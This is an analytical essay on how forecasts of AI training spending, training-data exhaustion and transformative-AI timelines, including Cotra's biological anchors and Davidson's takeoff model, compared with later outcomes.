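The most detailed record of a wrong spending forecast comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters, worked in teams and wrote down their reasons. One question was how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

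*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which Hadshar wrote with the institute, gives the superforecasters' median for 2024 as $35 million. From their medians for 2024 and 2050, she calculated that they expected spending to double every 8.4 years, or grow by less than 9% a year. That implies a record of about $300 million in 2050.

Runs have already reached roughly that level. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the cost of the most advanced models in the hundreds of millions of dollars and the growth in spending on large runs at 2.4-fold a year. The 2024 forecast also failed early. Hadshar points out that, by Epoch AI's estimates, somebody had spent more than $35 million on a run by 2023.

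Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of the models it released, including GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 accounted for only a third of that, it cost nearly five times the superforecasters' figure.

According to the teams' notes, most low forecasts came from multiplying the cost of recent runs by a modest factor. Several forecasters thought costs had been stuck near $10 million for years, and one team pointed out that GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million when OpenAI's trend implied hundreds of millions. This was a fair reading of the published runs, but the question also covered unpublished ones, which the forecasters did not mention. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than five months after the tournament closed, so its training was probably under way or finished while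 they were forecasting.

Other reasons concerned money. One team saw "serious belt-tightening" at Meta and Google, which was accurate in the autumn of 2022. But OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the tournament closed, and Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023. Another team cited Carey's article and noted that the 2018 trend would lead to $200 billion experiments by 2023 or 2024, more than the biggest companies could pay. This was a good reason to doubt tenfold growth, but it only weakly supported a forecast of 9% growth.

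Some teams expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset the growing size of models, so that spending would level off or fall after 2030. So far, companies have put the savings into more training and inference. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes this as a case of the Jevons paradox, in which a resource becomes cheaper and people use so much more of it that total spending rises.

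An expected shortage of training data was another reason for low forecasts. Earlier in 2022, the AI company DeepMind had trained a model called Chinchilla and found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. One team inferred that the largest models would soon run short of text, so GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla and would need less compute than people expected. The forecasters who gave higher figures cited competition between rich companies and the money that AI products might earn, and they have turned out to be right.

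The forecasts for 2024 and 2050 were wrong for different reasons. Going from $10 million in 2022 to $35 million at the end of 2024 means growth of almost 1.9-fold a year, close to the two- to threefold a year that Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* gave in 2024 for the previous eight years. So the error for 2024 probably came mostly from an outdated starting figure. The error for 2050 comes from the growth rate, because the forecasters expected a decades-old boom in computing to produce almost no further growth in the largest budgets.

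The superforecasters were also too cautious about hardware. Their medians implied that the price of compute would halve every 4.1 years from 2024 to 2050. In one team, five of eight members relied on outdated figures and predicted 2024 prices higher than those already available. According to Epoch AI, the performance per dollar of AI chips has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. The two measures differ because the tournament asked about the retail price of ordinary computing power, while Epoch AI tracks what companies spend on AI chips. Still, by 2023 the estimated FLOP per dollar was outside the superforecasters' 90% range.

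### One training run or the whole compute bill

A forecast of "the cost of the largest run" can refer to very different sums. AlphaGo Zero's final training run would have cost about $35 million at the prices Google charged outside customers for its chips. Carey guessed that Google's own cost was a tenth of that, around $3 million. He used $10 million to include the experiments that came before the final run. Epoch AI spreads the purchase price of the hardware over its useful life and counts only the share that falls within the run.

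Preliminary experiments now account for more compute spending than final training runs. Denain and Wu attribute only 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024 to final training runs. The rest went on small-scale trials, basic research, generating artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and final runs made up 22.6% and 12.3% of it, respectively. These shares are uncertain because Denain and Wu had to estimate the compute of several models, the rental price of chips and how efficiently the companies used them. The shares are also based on spending, and experiments typically use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a higher share of the FLOP.

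The compute used in a model's final training run can fall while the developer's spending on research compute rises. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

A company's total compute spending also includes the compute that serves its customers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The large cloud companies spend far more. In April 2026, Axios put their expected capital spending on AI for the year at almost $700 billion, including leases and power contracts.

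How wrong a spending forecast looks depends on whether it is compared with the cost of a single training run or with a company's broader spending on compute. The superforecasters' $35 million was several times too low for a final run, and OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost about 140 times that amount. No known training run has come near Carey's private ceiling of $20 billion, but Anthropic now spends on compute at an annual rate of twice that amount. Cotra assumed that somebody would pay for a $1 billion run by 2025, which looks too high for a single run and far too low for a leading company's research compute.

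An evaluator should score the quantity the forecaster named, and both Cotra's forecast and the tournament's questions were about a single run or experiment. But if experiments produce much of the progress, a forecast that tracks only the final run leaves out a growing input, and that omission is an error in the mapping.

### When would the text run out?

Language models learn mostly from text that people have written, and the supply is finite. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) compared the size of the largest training datasets with the stock of text, much as the simplest input-driven model compares growing compute with a fixed requirement. They forecast that developers would use up all high-quality text before 2026. Epoch AI, where they worked, gave a median date of mid-2024 if datasets kept growing at their historical rate (90% interval 2023.5 to 2025.7)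 and the start of 2024 if they grew in line with compute. For low-quality text, the medians were 2032 and 2040 respectively.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), the new version of the paper, revised the forecast. It estimated a usable stock of about 300 trillion tokens. A token is a piece of text that averages 0.8 of an English word. The median date for using up the stock moved to 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

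Villalobos and colleagues based their new estimate of the stock on the size of Google's index. They estimated that the searchable web has about 250 billion pages, with roughly 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they put the total at about 510 trillion tokens. They assumed that developers could use between 10% and 40% of this text without much loss of performance, and that training on the same text several times could be as useful as having up to five times as much text.

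For the demand, they averaged two projections. One extended the historical growth of datasets, 2.4-fold a year. The other calculated the text needed from the compute available:

D = √(20/6 × C)

D is the number of tokens and C the training compute in FLOP. The formula follows from two rules of thumb. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, and the Chinchilla research found that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a given amount of compute. A run of 5e28 FLOP would need about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the whole usable stock.

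### What changed between the two forecasts

Epoch AI attributes the four-year shift mainly to two findings. In 2022 the team had counted about 10 trillion tokens, split roughly evenly between web text and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could train better models than curated collections, which raised the estimated stock of high-quality text fivefold. Other experiments showed that models could train on the same text several times with little loss, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

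If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, a stock five times as large lasts 1.8 years longer, and allowing for repetition adds another 0.8 to 1.8 years. Together, these changes explain 2.6 to 3.7 years of the shift, and other changes in the estimates explain the rest. The order of the two corrections doesn't matter here, because both enlarge the stock and neither changes how fast datasets grow.

Repetition belongs to the mapping because it concerns how much a model can learn from a given text. The fivefold increase reflects what researchers had learned about which web text was good enough to train on, since the web itself had not grown fivefold in two years. Villalobos and colleagues define high-quality text as text that leads to better model performance, so nobody can measure its amount without looking at what AI can do. Under the strict definition of an input, only the raw amount of text qualifies,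 and nearly all of the revision was a correction to the mapping. If "usable text" is accepted as an input, it accounts for half or more of the explained shift.

The 2022 forecast of demand was very accurate. The largest datasets passed 10 trillion tokens in 2024, almost exactly when predicted. DBRX reportedly used 12 trillion and Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion. Training continued because developers used web text that the original estimate had excluded. The 2022 paper had warned that its conclusion might not hold if models came to use data more efficiently, if synthetic data proved useful or if the scaling laws were wrong.

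### Text in 2026

The interval in the revised forecast has only just begun, so it is too early in 2026 to judge the forecast. The formula gives about 40 trillion tokens for a run the size of Grok 4's, roughly an eighth of the usable stock. Compute would have to grow another hundredfold to use the whole stock. At fivefold growth a year from mid-2025, that would take just under three years, until mid-2028, which is the same year as the forecast.

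However, developers do not follow the formula exactly. Many "overtrain", training a smaller model on more text than the formula recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run. Epoch AI calculated that the stock would last only until 2027 if the largest models had five times the recommended ratio of text to parameters. But much of today's training consists of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. That uses a lot of compute and little new human text.

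Running out of text would not necessarily stop progress either. Developers could keep the dataset fixed and enlarge the model. Epoch AI estimates that this would match the gains from up to two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling before the gains level off. Developers can also train on synthetic data, which is text generated by AI systems. In 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues judged the evidence on synthetic data mixed at the time, with good results mainly in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. By 2026, Denain and Wu were listing synthetic data generation among the ordinary costs of developing a model.

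Tamay Besiroglu, one of the paper's authors, nevertheless told Fortune (2024) that there was "a serious bottleneck here", because developers who run short of data can no longer scale up efficiently. The paper predicted that they would find a way around the shortage. The forecast of when the text will run out is therefore much firmer than any inference from it about the pace of AI.

### Did the errors point the same way?

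| Forecast | What it assumed about the trend | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2018: compute grows tenfold a year | Continues for several years | Much too high |
| CSET 2022: efficiency replaces large increases in compute | Slows soon | Too low |
| XPT 2022: costliest run at $35 million in 2024, then doubling every 8.4 years | Nearly stops | Too low |
| XPT 2022: price of compute halves every 4.1 years | Stays slow | Too slow so far |
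| Villalobos and colleagues 2022: high-quality text runs out by about 2024 | Demand continues and meets a limit | Too early |
| Epoch AI 2024: run costs grow two- to threefold a year and pass $1 billion by 2027 | Continues | Open |

The errors have no common direction. One forecast extended the fastest recent trend and was too high, while those that expected growth to reach a limit soon were too low. The forecasts from 2022 all expected inputs to grow more slowly, or to run out sooner, than they did. This is weaker evidence of a general bias than it seems, because the forecasts were not independent. Tournament teams used the supposed shortage of text as a reason to predict low spending, so the error about data contributed to the error about spending.

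The forecasters who relied on limits mostly had sound arguments that the 2018 trend could not continue, but they wrongly expected hardly any growth instead of slower growth. Hadshar mentions a later analysis, based on more systems than OpenAI's, that found compute doubling about every six months, which is close to the rate since then. Trends over many systems and long periods have so far been better guides than either the steepest recent trend or the expectation that growth would soon stop.

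The current trend will eventually reach the same kind of limit. If the largest run costs $500 million today and that cost grows 3.5-fold a year, it will pass Carey's $20 billion in three years and his $200 billion in five. The computing power of new AI chips is growing only 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as that of the largest runs, so those runs take a growing share of the supply. They still have some room to grow, since the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

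Analysts disagree about which limit will matter first. Five large technology companies were on course to be spending more on capital investment by the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's plans to argue that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Training time may limit growth sooner. About a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 came from longer runs, and Epoch AI expects that compute growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer and developers don't add enough chips to compensate.

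## How does the biological anchors model turn compute into a date?

Biological anchors works like the simplest input-driven model, except that it counts better algorithms as a reduction in the compute required instead of an increase in effective compute. Both methods give the same date. For each year up to 2100, biological anchors gives the probability that the biggest spender could afford the compute to train a transformative model in a single run.

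According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec, like Kurzweil, compared computers with the brain. He predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Cotra uses the brain as what Epoch AI calls a "proof of concept". Some amount of compute "trained" the brain, so a related amount might train a machine. But it isn't obvious what counts as training a brain, and Cotra came up with six answers.

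### From a brain to a training run

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, puts about two thirds of the weight on estimates that start from the brain's computing power, which she takes to be roughly 1e15 FLOP per second. She assumes that a transformative AI (TAI) model would need ten times as much, because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's. Paul Christiano, one of her technical advisers, had found that machines tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts.

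Her unit is the FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is as much experience as a person has in one second, enough to hear two or three words. A fast computer can get through it in far less time.

Cotra next estimated the number of parameters. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and she expected a model working at human speed to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. A model that runs on 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would then have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. She settled on about 3e14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses, or connections between neurons, in the brain.

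The compute for training follows from a formula:

Train FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, about 1e16 FLOP.
- H is the horizon length, meaning how many subjective seconds of experience go into one training example.
- P is the number of parameters, about 3e14.
- K and α are constants from a scaling law, and K × P^α is the number of training examples the model needs. With α at about 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples.

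Multiplying the number of examples by their length gives the total experience in subjective seconds, and multiplying that by F gives the total compute.

Cotra works through a small case, a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. She assumes that an hour of play shows whether it has learned a game, and that it needs 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and 3e9 parameters, which puts it between a bee and a mouse. With K at 1,700:

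3,600 × 1e11 × 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8 ≈ 2e25 FLOP

Her report prints 1e11 instead of 3e9 in the last term, but only 3e9 gives her result. At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, the run would cost $200 million. She thought the cost explained why nobody had built such a model, since it would not be worth much.

For the transformative model, she combined probability distributions for all of these quantities. Multiplying the central values does not reproduce her medians. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the product is about 2e32 FLOP, about 20 times her published median, so a faithful re-run has to start from her distributions.

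The estimate of the brain's computing power affects the result twice, because a model that does more computation also has more parameters and needs more examples. If that estimate is ten times too high, the training compute requirement is about 60 times too high.

### How long is a training example?

Cotra was more uncertain about the horizon length than about anything else in the model. She considered every value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, a range of about eight orders of magnitude. The compute requirement is proportional to the horizon length. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback about once a second, while a model that learns to run a company might have to wait months for feedback on a decision.

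Her argument for long horizons starts from how slowly neural networks learn. GPT-3 processed as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years, and DeepMind's AlphaStar played 400,000 years' worth of the game StarCraft. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as quickly as a person does, and that researchers were unlikely to write a learning method that good by hand. They would instead have to train a network to learn quickly, a process called meta-learning. Evolution seems to have produced fast learners by selecting among animals whose generations lasted months or years. A training process that did the same might need examples of similar length.

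She also saw several ways to shorten the horizon. Human raters can reward a sensible step without waiting for its consequences. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and string them together, and some skills learned over minutes may carry over to tasks that take days. OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 used a horizon of about two minutes and still beat strong players in games that take about 20 minutes.

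Most real tasks mix short and long skills, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. In one of Cotra's calculations, a fixed share of the training goes to the shortest skills, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. An 80% share gives an average horizon of 15 minutes, while a 20% share gives 4.4 years, more than five orders of magnitude longer. She had no data to choose between these values, so she divided the range into three bands and made a separate estimate for each.

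### The six anchors

Each of the three bands is one of the six anchors. In subjective time, the short horizon runs from one second to 17 minutes, the medium horizon from 17 minutes to about 12 days, and the long horizon from about 12 days to 32 years.

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. That comes to 1e24 FLOP over about 32 years, or a billion seconds. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand, partly because existing systems needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime.

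The genome anchor keeps the brain's computing power but assumes that the model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, with horizons of one to 32 years. The evolution anchor covers all the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed 1e21 creatures alive at a time, each with roughly the computing power of a nematode worm (1e4 FLOP per second), for 1e16 seconds. This gives 1e41 FLOP. (The figure of 1e45 in Astral Codex Ten's retrospective is wrong.)

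| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight | Requirement halves every | Largest total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 1e28 | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
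| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% | – | – |

The medians alone span 13 orders of magnitude, and each has a wide distribution around it.

Cotra made one correction to account for the fact that transformative AI did not exist yet. If 1e23 FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run, were enough, some company would probably have built it already. She therefore ruled out values below 1e23 FLOP and reduced the probability of values from there up to 1e27, with smaller reductions for higher values. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and raised its median from 1e27 to 1e28. It removed about 10% of the short-horizon distribution and hardly affected the others.

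Cotra set the weights by judgement. She doubted the genome anchor partly because it would have made the video-game learner cost less than $3 million, and nobody had managed to build one. She favoured the medium horizon because a model that can plan over hours or days seemed much more useful than one limited to minutes, and because the shortcuts seemed likely to shorten a horizon of months by two or three orders of magnitude. She thought someone could defend a 25% chance that even the evolution anchor was too low, but not a 50% chance. By her estimate, AlphaStar had used less compute than one second of evolution, and it could already do much more than the earliest animals with neurons.

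The most ridiculed anchors, those based on worms and genomes, affect the forecast less than they seem to. Astral Codex Ten points out that the lowest and highest anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. The forecast therefore depends more on the choice of horizon, which is uncertain.

### Better algorithms

For each anchor, Cotra estimates how quickly algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement and how far the requirement can fall in total. She started from a measured halving time of 16 months for image recognition and lengthened it to between 2 and 3.5 years, because she expected slower progress on a task that nobody could yet measure or optimise directly.

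The two parameters vary between anchors. According to an explanation Hadshar quotes, if the requirement is already very low, as the lifetime anchor implies, there should be less left to gain and further progress should be harder. The medium-horizon median can fall from 3e34 FLOP to 3e31, and the evolution median from 1e41 to 1e36.

The limits would take effect well before 2100. If the requirement fell at a constant rate, it would reach its minimum after 20 years for the short and medium horizons and after 33 years for evolution. Cotra let progress slow gradually as it approached the limit, so her curves take longer. Anyone who re-runs the model with faster algorithmic progress has to decide whether to change the limits too, because doubling the rate alone would only produce the same total gain in half the time.

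### What could a developer afford?

Cotra assumed that the largest training run of 2025 would have a budget of $1 billion and get 4e17 FLOP per dollar, for a total of 4e26 FLOP. That is close to the compute used in the largest known run of that year.

She then assumed, for reasons Hadshar lists, that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. Performance per dollar had recently doubled only about every 3.5 years, but an older, faster trend had lasted much longer, and NVIDIA's new A100 chip was a large improvement on its predecessor. Cotra also expected a further one-off gain of about sixfold from chips designed for AI, with half an order of magnitude coming from cheaper data movement and the rest from less precise arithmetic. She capped price-performance at 1e24 FLOP per dollar, and considered her hardware forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her estimates.

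To reach the budget of $1 billion in 2025, spending on the largest run had to double every six months from the $2 million to $8 million that Cotra guessed the largest unpublished runs had cost. She estimated spending after 2025 by working backwards from 2040. The largest technology companies had $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash and market values near $1 trillion, and she thought they could borrow 10% to 50% of their market value for a promising enough project. A whole project might cost two to ten times as much as its final training run, so $100 billion for the run seemed possible.

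Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling every 2.3 years. Cotra's text rounds this to about two, while Hadshar lists 2.5 as the value in the model.

The size of the economy eventually limits spending. Cotra capped the cost of the largest training run at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which she expected to grow by 3% a year. For comparison, the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's US GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme about 3.6% over its four peak years. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts 1% of US GDP at $233 billion in 2021. A budget that doubles every 2.5 years from 2025 would reach the cap in the late 2040s.

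These assumptions include a sharp slowdown after 2025. Until then, budgets grow fourfold a year and affordable compute grows more than fivefold. Afterwards, affordable compute grows only about 1.7-fold a year. This slowdown comes entirely from the spending forecast and accounts for much of the wait until 2050.

### From two curves to a probability

The medium-horizon anchor shows how the parts fit together. Suppose that prices, budgets and algorithms all change at Cotra's rates, without slowing gradually as they near their limits:

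| Year | Largest budget | FLOP per dollar | Affordable FLOP | Required FLOP (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4e17 | 4e26 | 5e33 |
| 2035 | $16 billion | 6e18 | 1e29 | 2e32 |
| 2045 | $256 billion | 1e20 | 3e31 | 3e31 |

The curves meet around 2045. Since the required figure is a median, this gives even odds in 2045 if the medium-horizon anchor is right. The full model repeats the comparison for every anchor and adds up the results:

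probability in year t = sum over anchors of (weight × share of the anchor's distribution that is affordable in year t)

Hadshar reports that Cotra's best guesses give a probability of transformative AI of about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability cannot go much above 90%, because Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if it required more compute than any of the anchors predicts.

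Transformative AI could come later than the first affordable run if, for example, the model proved hard to make reliable, or earlier if developers found a cheaper route, such as several specialised systems instead of one general model. Cotra thought these possibilities roughly balanced at the median. She regarded any median between 2040 and 2080 as plausible.

The probabilities express only part of her uncertainty, because the requirement has a distribution but price-performance, budgets and the halving times each have a single value for a given year and anchor. Astral Codex Ten cites Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research, who thought this made the model overconfident. A wrong growth rate moves the whole curve, and the curve's width doesn't account for that possibility.

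The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model added little to the assumption that Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing, would continue. This criticism applies better to the figure for 2100 than to the median. Between 2025 and 2050, cheaper chips multiply affordable compute by about 1,000 and bigger budgets by about 550, while better algorithms cut the medium-horizon requirement by a factor of up to 1,000. By 2100, cheaper chips have multiplied affordable compute by 2.5 million and bigger budgets by only a few thousand.

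### Which parts are inputs?

| Part of the model | Status |
|---|---|
| Running compute, parameters, horizon length, scaling constants | Mapping |
| Weights of the anchors | Mapping |
| Assumption that transformative AI comes when the run is affordable | Mapping |
| Halving times and limits for the requirement | Disputed |
| FLOP per dollar and its growth | Input |
| Largest budget, its growth and the cap at 1% of GDP | Input |

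Algorithmic progress is hard to classify as either an input or part of the model, even within Cotra's own framework. The rate of a pure input would be the same whichever anchor was right, but her rates and limits depend on the anchor, so they are partly claims about how difficult transformative AI is.

The spending forecast also depends on a view about AI's capability. Cotra asked how much a company would pay if it had already spent $1 billion on a training run and saw a chance to train a transformative model. If AI had disappointed investors, her budget for 2040 would have been wrong for a reason that had little to do with technology companies' finances.

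### The 2022 revision

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040. She raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and gave a 15% chance by 2030. These were overall judgements that drew on more than the model.

The largest input correction was to the price of compute. Hadshar shows that Cotra raised her figure for 2025 nearly tenfold, from 4e17 to 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar. She raised it because the A100 offered two to three times as much compute per dollar as the chip she had used, large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price, and developers were using about half of their chips' theoretical capacity instead of a third. In the simplified medium-horizon calculation, this change alone moves the date from 2045 to 2041.

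She partly offset this with a more cautious view of spending. Technology shares had fallen, and a $1 billion training run by 2025 seemed a little less likely.

But the first reason she gave was a change to the mapping. In 2020 she imagined that a transformative model would do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough. If people needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI developers that made the field ten times faster would cut the wait to one year. Her definition of transformative AI stayed the same, but she now thought a less capable model could bring it about.

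This also weakened the case for long horizons. A model that writes and tests code gets quick feedback, and it might speed up AI research even if it learns new skills less efficiently than a person does. Cotra therefore took short horizons more seriously and added a separate anchor for scaled-up versions of the GPT models.

One update in the other direction shows how much the forecast depends on anchoring to the brain. The Chinchilla results implied that α should be 1 rather than 0.8. Cotra took this as a reason for a later date, because a brain-sized model would need more data than she had assumed. Some readers found this backwards, since Chinchilla reached a given performance with less compute and developers could still train models the old way. Both inferences are valid. Cotra's model fixes the size of the network and estimates how much data it needs, while her critics fixed the performance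 and asked how little compute a developer would need to reach it. The critics' question is closer to the decision developers face.

The ten-year shift therefore comes from a better estimate of an input and a new view of what a transformative model must be able to do, not from re-running the biological anchors model. Cotra considered the new view more important.

### Davidson's model of automated research

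Cotra set the growth of budgets, price-performance and algorithms in advance, whereas in Davidson's takeoff speeds model that growth depends partly on what AI can already do.

Davidson kept the comparison between a compute requirement and a supply that grows with spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms. His requirement is a single number that the user can change. The biological anchors are one way to choose it, but someone who distrusts them can enter 1e30 or 1e35 FLOP for other reasons without changing the rest of the model.

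He added a feedback loop. The model divides research and other work into tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute grows. Automating research tasks speeds up progress in algorithms and chips, which raises effective compute and lets AI take over still more tasks. The tasks that AI cannot yet do limit the acceleration, because research still depends on the people who do them.

To describe this transition, Davidson compared the effective compute needed to train AI that could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks with the amount needed to train AI that could do all of them. He called the difference the effective FLOP gap. Suppose the gap is four orders of magnitude and effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year. Without feedback, crossing the gap takes eight years. If automated research doubles the growth rate halfway across, it takes six.

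The gap also affects the date of full automation. For a fixed final requirement, a wider gap means that partial automation starts with less compute, and therefore earlier. AI then begins to speed up research sooner, so full automation can also come sooner, even though the transition lasts longer. According to Astral Codex Ten, adding this feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The size of the gap is part of the mapping, since it can't be determined from records of spending or chip sales.

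The feedback also makes the model harder to re-run. In Cotra's model, an evaluator can replace a projected growth rate with the measured one. Davidson's model takes only the starting values and the growth that does not depend on AI as inputs, and calculates the rest of the growth. If AI already helps researchers improve algorithms, the measured rate includes that help, so using that rate as the starting rate would count the same acceleration twice.

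## What does biological anchors predict when given the real inputs?

Cotra's forecast of affordable compute starts in 2025, so an evaluator can now check its starting value and how fast its inputs have grown since 2020. A limit she set on future algorithmic progress largely determines how far the corrections move the forecast date.

### The largest run of 2025

Cotra's figure of 4e26 FLOP for the largest training run of 2025 was only 20% below Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, even though the compute used in frontier runs had grown more than a thousandfold in five years.

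Part of this accuracy was luck. Epoch AI separately estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips, which cost $490 million at about $2 an hour. That budget was half of what Cotra assumed, but each dollar bought about 2.5 times as much compute as she assumed.

| | Budget | FLOP per dollar | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra in 2020, for 2025 | $1 billion | 4e17 | 4e26 |
| Cotra in 2022, for 2025 | $1 billion | 3.8e18 | 3.8e27 |
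| XPT superforecasters in 2022, for 2024 | $35 million | 7e17 | 2.5e25 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | $490 million | 1e18 | 5e26 |

Cotra had good reasons for raising her price-performance figure in 2022, but the new figure was further from Grok 4's than the old one. Combined with a $1 billion budget, the new figure gives a total more than seven times too high. The superforecasters came closest on price-performance, although newer chips had already exceeded their range by 2023. The chip figures are based on list prices, whereas the Grok 4 figure is the compute the run used divided by the cost of renting the chips.

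xAI has disclosed little about Grok 4, and Epoch AI warns that its estimates rest on vague public statements. But even a twofold error would move the date for Cotra's medium-horizon anchor by only about 15 months at her growth rates. Up to 2025, then, raw compute did not cause the miss.

Her assumptions about the following years look worse. In her forecast, affordable compute grows only about 1.7-fold a year after 2025, while training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows no slowdown in compute spending at Anthropic or OpenAI by November 2026. The spending figures cover whole companies, and no developer has disclosed a training run larger than Grok 4, so single runs may have grown more slowly.

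### Growth in effective compute

Scott Alexander compares growth rates instead of levels in his 2026 retrospective for Astral Codex Ten. He finds that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Raw compute alone grew 3.6-fold a year, as fast as they had expected compute and algorithms to grow together, and better algorithms contributed another factor of 3.0.

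On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the shortfall comes from algorithms, which the forecasters expected to improve 1.3-fold a year. Alexander attributes the rest to the length of training runs, which both forecasters ignored. This omission matters less for Cotra because a longer run costs more and her budget covers the whole run.

Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition systems and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet. The best system of 2019 needed 44 times less than AlexNet. The 16-month halving time she started from is based on this result and implies 1.7-fold progress a year. That halving time accounts for about 70% of the shortfall in algorithmic progress, and her decision to lengthen it accounts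 for the other 30%.

Alexander thinks the source misled her because matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Researchers have already made the simple improvements on easy tasks, and later research found that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. He concludes that correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations.

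### Crox's re-run of Davidson's model

Crox's 2025 calculation is the most detailed published attempt at a re-run, although it uses Davidson's model rather than Cotra's. Its milestone is full automation, the point at which AI could do any task that people did for pay in 2020, at a competitive price and after at most a year of preparation.

Crox first updated the growth rates. Epoch AI's figures at the time implied that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, with physical compute growing four- to fivefold and algorithms improving threefold. The model has no setting for algorithmic progress. It calculates this from the growth of research effort, assuming that each doubling of effort yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Crox kept this assumption and set research effort to grow 2.4-fold a year to reproduce the threefold improvement, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. This is weaker than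 measuring the growth of research effort directly.

His other change lowered the compute requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, a reduction of almost four orders of magnitude. He estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had used about 1e27 effective FLOP and could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more compute, so a system at 2.5% needs about 5.3 more, which puts the requirement at 2e32 FLOP.

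The new growth rates alone moved the date from about 2040 to late 2034, the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032, and both together gave late 2028. How the shift of about 11 years divides depends on the order of the corrections:

| Years of the shift due to | Growth rates | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rates corrected first | 5 | 6 |
| Requirement corrected first | 3 | 8 |
| Average of both orders | 4 | 7 |

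Crox attributes about half of the shift to the growth rates, which is the result when the growth rates are changed first. Averaging over both orders, as Shapley's rule does, attributes about four years to the inputs, including algorithmic progress, and seven to the mapping.

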